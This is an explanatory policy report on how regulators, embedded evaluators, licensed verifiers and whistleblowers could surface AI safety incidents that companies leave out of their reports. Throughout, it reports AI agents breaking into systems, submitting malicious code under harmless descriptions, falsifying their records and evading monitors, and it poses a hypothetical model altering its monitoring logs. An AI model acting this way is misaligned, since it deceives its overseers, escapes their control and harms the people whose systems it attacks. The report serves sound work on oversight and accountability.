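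AI has no close equivalent of a pilot's licence. A researcher who notices that a model has evaded its monitors usually has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so protecting that researcher is a matter for whistleblower law. An independent recipient for reports still makes sense in AI, because staff and companies might be more candid with a body that can't fine them.

The Southwest case is more relevant to governments planning to protect AI companies that report on time, as Australia's may be. A law could protect a developer that reports an incident within a few days and stops the activity that caused it, but not one that knew of the problem and carried on. Whether OpenAI kept its protection under such a law would depend partly on what it knew before it contained its agents, which is disputed. Investigators would need the company's records as well as its report to settle that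 dispute.

### What AI lacks

The antidepressant trials were easy to compare because they tested nearly the same thing, whether patients' depression improved more on the drug than on a placebo. The company also chose each trial's main measure in advance. AI developers have no such agreed tests for most dangers. GAO's chatbot tests, for example, had no baseline for comparison. Without a fixed measure, a developer can replace a test that its model fails with one that it passes, and readers may not notice. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found that journal articles presented ten failed antidepressant trials as successes, in some cases by swapping main and secondary measures. The researchers could detect this only because the FDA had the original plans.

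AI also lacks a defined list of studies. A drug trial takes weeks and involves hundreds of patients, so nobody disputes whether it happened. An AI developer can run a thousand tests overnight, many of them only to check that the software works. A list of every test would be useless, but a regulator could require developers to register a test and its pass mark before running it if they will use the result to decide whether to release a model or deploy it internally. A developer might then try each test informally first and register only those it expected to pass, whereas drug companies can seldom afford to run a trial twice. The registration would therefore have to state how many times the developer had already run the test or a similar one, and inspectors would need to be able to check that number against the company's computer logs.

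Finally, the regulator needs staff who can assess the reports it receives. The FDA employs doctors and statisticians who reach their own conclusion about each trial, which made Turner's comparison possible. EPA's reports each took at most 13 hours to screen, or about five full-time staff for the whole country. An AI incident could take far longer and require more specialised skills. After the attack on Hugging Face, a reviewer would have had to notice that some of the agents' records were false. Cal OES specialises in disasters, while CAISI has more of the right experts but depends on developers' consent.

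## Can outside evaluators and employees supply what companies leave out?

A regulator can also learn about a company's findings from outside evaluators, who sometimes work inside AI companies, and from employees who are willing to talk. Either may know about a finding that the company left out of its reports. But evaluators are usually there at the company's invitation, and employees have usually agreed to keep its information confidential.

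### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

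METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company may demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic had wanted more control. Reuters reported the same week that it and OpenAI had both sought a large say over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

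So far, only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level for evaluators who would receive less information than METR but could publish without approval.

The six evaluators have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's work.

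Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that bank examiners work for a government that can demand records and punish a bank that refuses, while Anthropic chose METR and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

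OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, but three weeks with one system is much less than the continuing access Amodei described.

### What the evaluators found at Anthropic

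METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November, so the work must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei made his pledge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also described three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training since July.

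METR reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's August risk report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Like a recorded dissent in an intelligence estimate, METR's disagreement is useful to a regulator because it comes from someone who has seen the evidence. But METR published it almost four months after the date Anthropic's assessment covered, and could not show readers all its reasons. The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". A regulator would at least know that this evidence exists and could ask Anthropic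 for it.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had much less access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It also set the period the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July.

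This scope excluded the agents' use of message boards since May and their break-in to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. METR could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail, but not OpenAI's conduct.

The day before the agreement, METR published a list, summarised by The Decoder, of what a thorough outside investigation would need. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

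| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Long conversations with nine researchers |
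| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the internal model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

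They tested the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Regulators could use the same method to check whether a company's records are complete, although it works best when the two sets of records come from different sources, and in this case OpenAI supplied both.

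Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the small pieces of text that models process, so the investigators could not read most of them. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read them instead, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. It wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators never caught the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

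OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues wrote at the top of the published version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

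They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR accepts no money from developers for its risk assessments, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. It still needs the companies' permission to get access.

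### What a company finds when outsiders are coming

Anthropic found one of its own incidents because it was preparing records for METR. Before disclosing three break-ins on 30 July, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. One of those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

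Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The episode suggests that companies search more carefully when someone else will see the records. It does not show that an evaluator can uncover something a company wants to hide, because Anthropic hadn't known about the fourth incident.

Evaluators can also correct what legislators have heard from companies, since a committee that hears from both can compare their accounts. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company later walked the letter back. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry.

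### Can an outsider vouch for a redaction?

Anthropic has let METR read the full text of some of its redacted reports, so an outsider can judge the cuts. In 2025 the company wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions and received more evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was very low and considered the redactions justified.

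METR also received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear but needing more analysis in some places.

In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of its models automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identifies, where possible, the conclusions that rely on this evidence, so readers know what they can't check for themselves. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text and promised another review if the changes affected its opinions.

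A reviewer with the full text can tell the public whether a company has blacked out a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Senator Hawley had no such reviewer for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. Even a reviewer with the full text can't tell whether managers kept a finding out of the report altogether, because there would be no redaction to question.

The risk is greatest when the reviewer can read only the company's own report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

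A veto makes even a favourable review less convincing, because readers would not necessarily learn of a review that Anthropic had blocked. Published test results are less convincing for the same reason if the company could have hidden bad ones. The terms announced in October largely remove this problem for METR's team, but not for evaluators such as SecureBio.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also ask outsiders to review a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

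### Verifiers chosen by the company

The FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to give outsiders access. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so the developer could not limit an investigation to 18 days in June and July.

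A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the summary of the bill mentions no duty to pass on less urgent findings. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had asked for reports would receive the redacted version of the audit report.

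The verifier would have the unusually broad task of judging whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Two honest verifiers could study the same evidence and disagree because one expected the model to cure more diseases.

Critics of this kind of system worry that developers would choose their own verifiers. The developer would presumably also pay the verifier, so a verifier that raised an alarm might lose the contract, and other developers might then avoid it. The bill's sponsors rely on licensing to counter this. The Under Secretary would oversee the verifiers, the law would forbid material misrepresentations in their reports, and GAO would report to Congress every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

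Licensing helps most against verifiers that are caught lying, and less against those that don't look very hard, because their reports may contain no false statements. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that pollution auditors hired by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

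Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them through a levy on developers. Random assignment would achieve little while only two or three organisations had the necessary skills, but rechecking their work would help from the start. AI verifiers would still be harder to check than pollution auditors, because no instrument can measure whether a model is safe.

The government already has a weaker promise from the industry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can choose and pay its own auditor, limit what the auditor sees, and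 refuse to give the government the results.

### What employees may say, and to whom

In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most of its former employees from the promise.

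A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published an open letter. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did little to help because it covers reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that its staff had other ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board.

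The new reporting laws partly address the letter's concerns, because a company that hides a reportable incident may now be breaking the law. California's SB 53 also protects some employees directly. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

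However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer in California learns that her company's internal model has altered its monitoring logs, as in the earlier example, and that her managers have decided not to report it, though she believes the law required them to.

| Whom she tells | Does the law protect her? |
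|---|---|
| The state Attorney General | Yes under SB 53 if safety incidents are part of her job, and otherwise probably under California's general whistleblower law |
| Cal OES | Probably, under the general law |
| A congressional committee | Less clear, because SB 53 does not say whether Congress is a "federal authority", but the general law protects testimony to public bodies that are holding an inquiry |
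| A journalist | Not under SB 53 |

The general law protects employees who report a suspected breach of law, whatever their job. Federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach. The engineer would have much weaker protection if she thought the model was dangerous but agreed with her managers that no law required a report. She would then have to rely on SB 53's protection for reports of a specific and substantial danger, which covers her only if her job involves dealing with safety incidents.

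The Attorney General may pass her report on to state legislators and, from 2027, must publish anonymized yearly figures on such reports.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill most of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who told a regulator or a member of Congress about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and no employment contract could take these rights away. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

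Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak, and those who do may not disclose a specific finding. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and complained publicly that companies were not being "nearly careful enough". His former job makes this criticism credible, but it was mainly about the companies' culture, which gives a regulator less to investigate than a missing test result would.

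### Which of them would have revealed the altered logs?

| Source | Who grants access | What they can see | Who may publish or receive the finding | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly everything its own risk assessors see | METR may publish, with limited redactions | Anthropic or METR |
| A reviewer of redactions | The company | The full report, and sometimes answers to questions | The reviewer, sometimes only with the company's approval | The company |
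| A licensed verifier (proposed) | The law, though the company picks the verifier | Unredacted records at any time | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | The company could presumably change verifiers, but would still need one |
| An employee | The company, by hiring her | Whatever her work involves | The Attorney General or a federal authority | The company can dismiss her, but not lawfully for a protected report |

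The person reviewing the redactions would be the least likely to reveal the altered logs. If the managers had left the finding out of the full report, the reviewer would learn about it only by asking the right question.

A licensed verifier would have a right to see the logs and might find the alterations. But the managers would argue that nobody was in immediate danger. If the verifier agreed, the bill would not clearly require it to tell the government anything, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client would have little reason to volunteer the information.

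METR's team would have a better chance of making the finding public, because it can publish without waiting for an emergency. But it would first have to notice the alterations among a huge number of records, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it regretted making it. Ending the arrangement would be conspicuous, though, and regulators would have good reason to ask why.

The engineer already knows about the logs. Of the four, she is the most likely to know about a finding that her company has decided to keep quiet, but she also has the most to lose by reporting it. Embedded evaluators can make reporting easier. Anthropic lets its employees speak to METR's team much as they would to a colleague, so an engineer there who would never write to the Attorney General could still mention the logs to someone who is free to publish.
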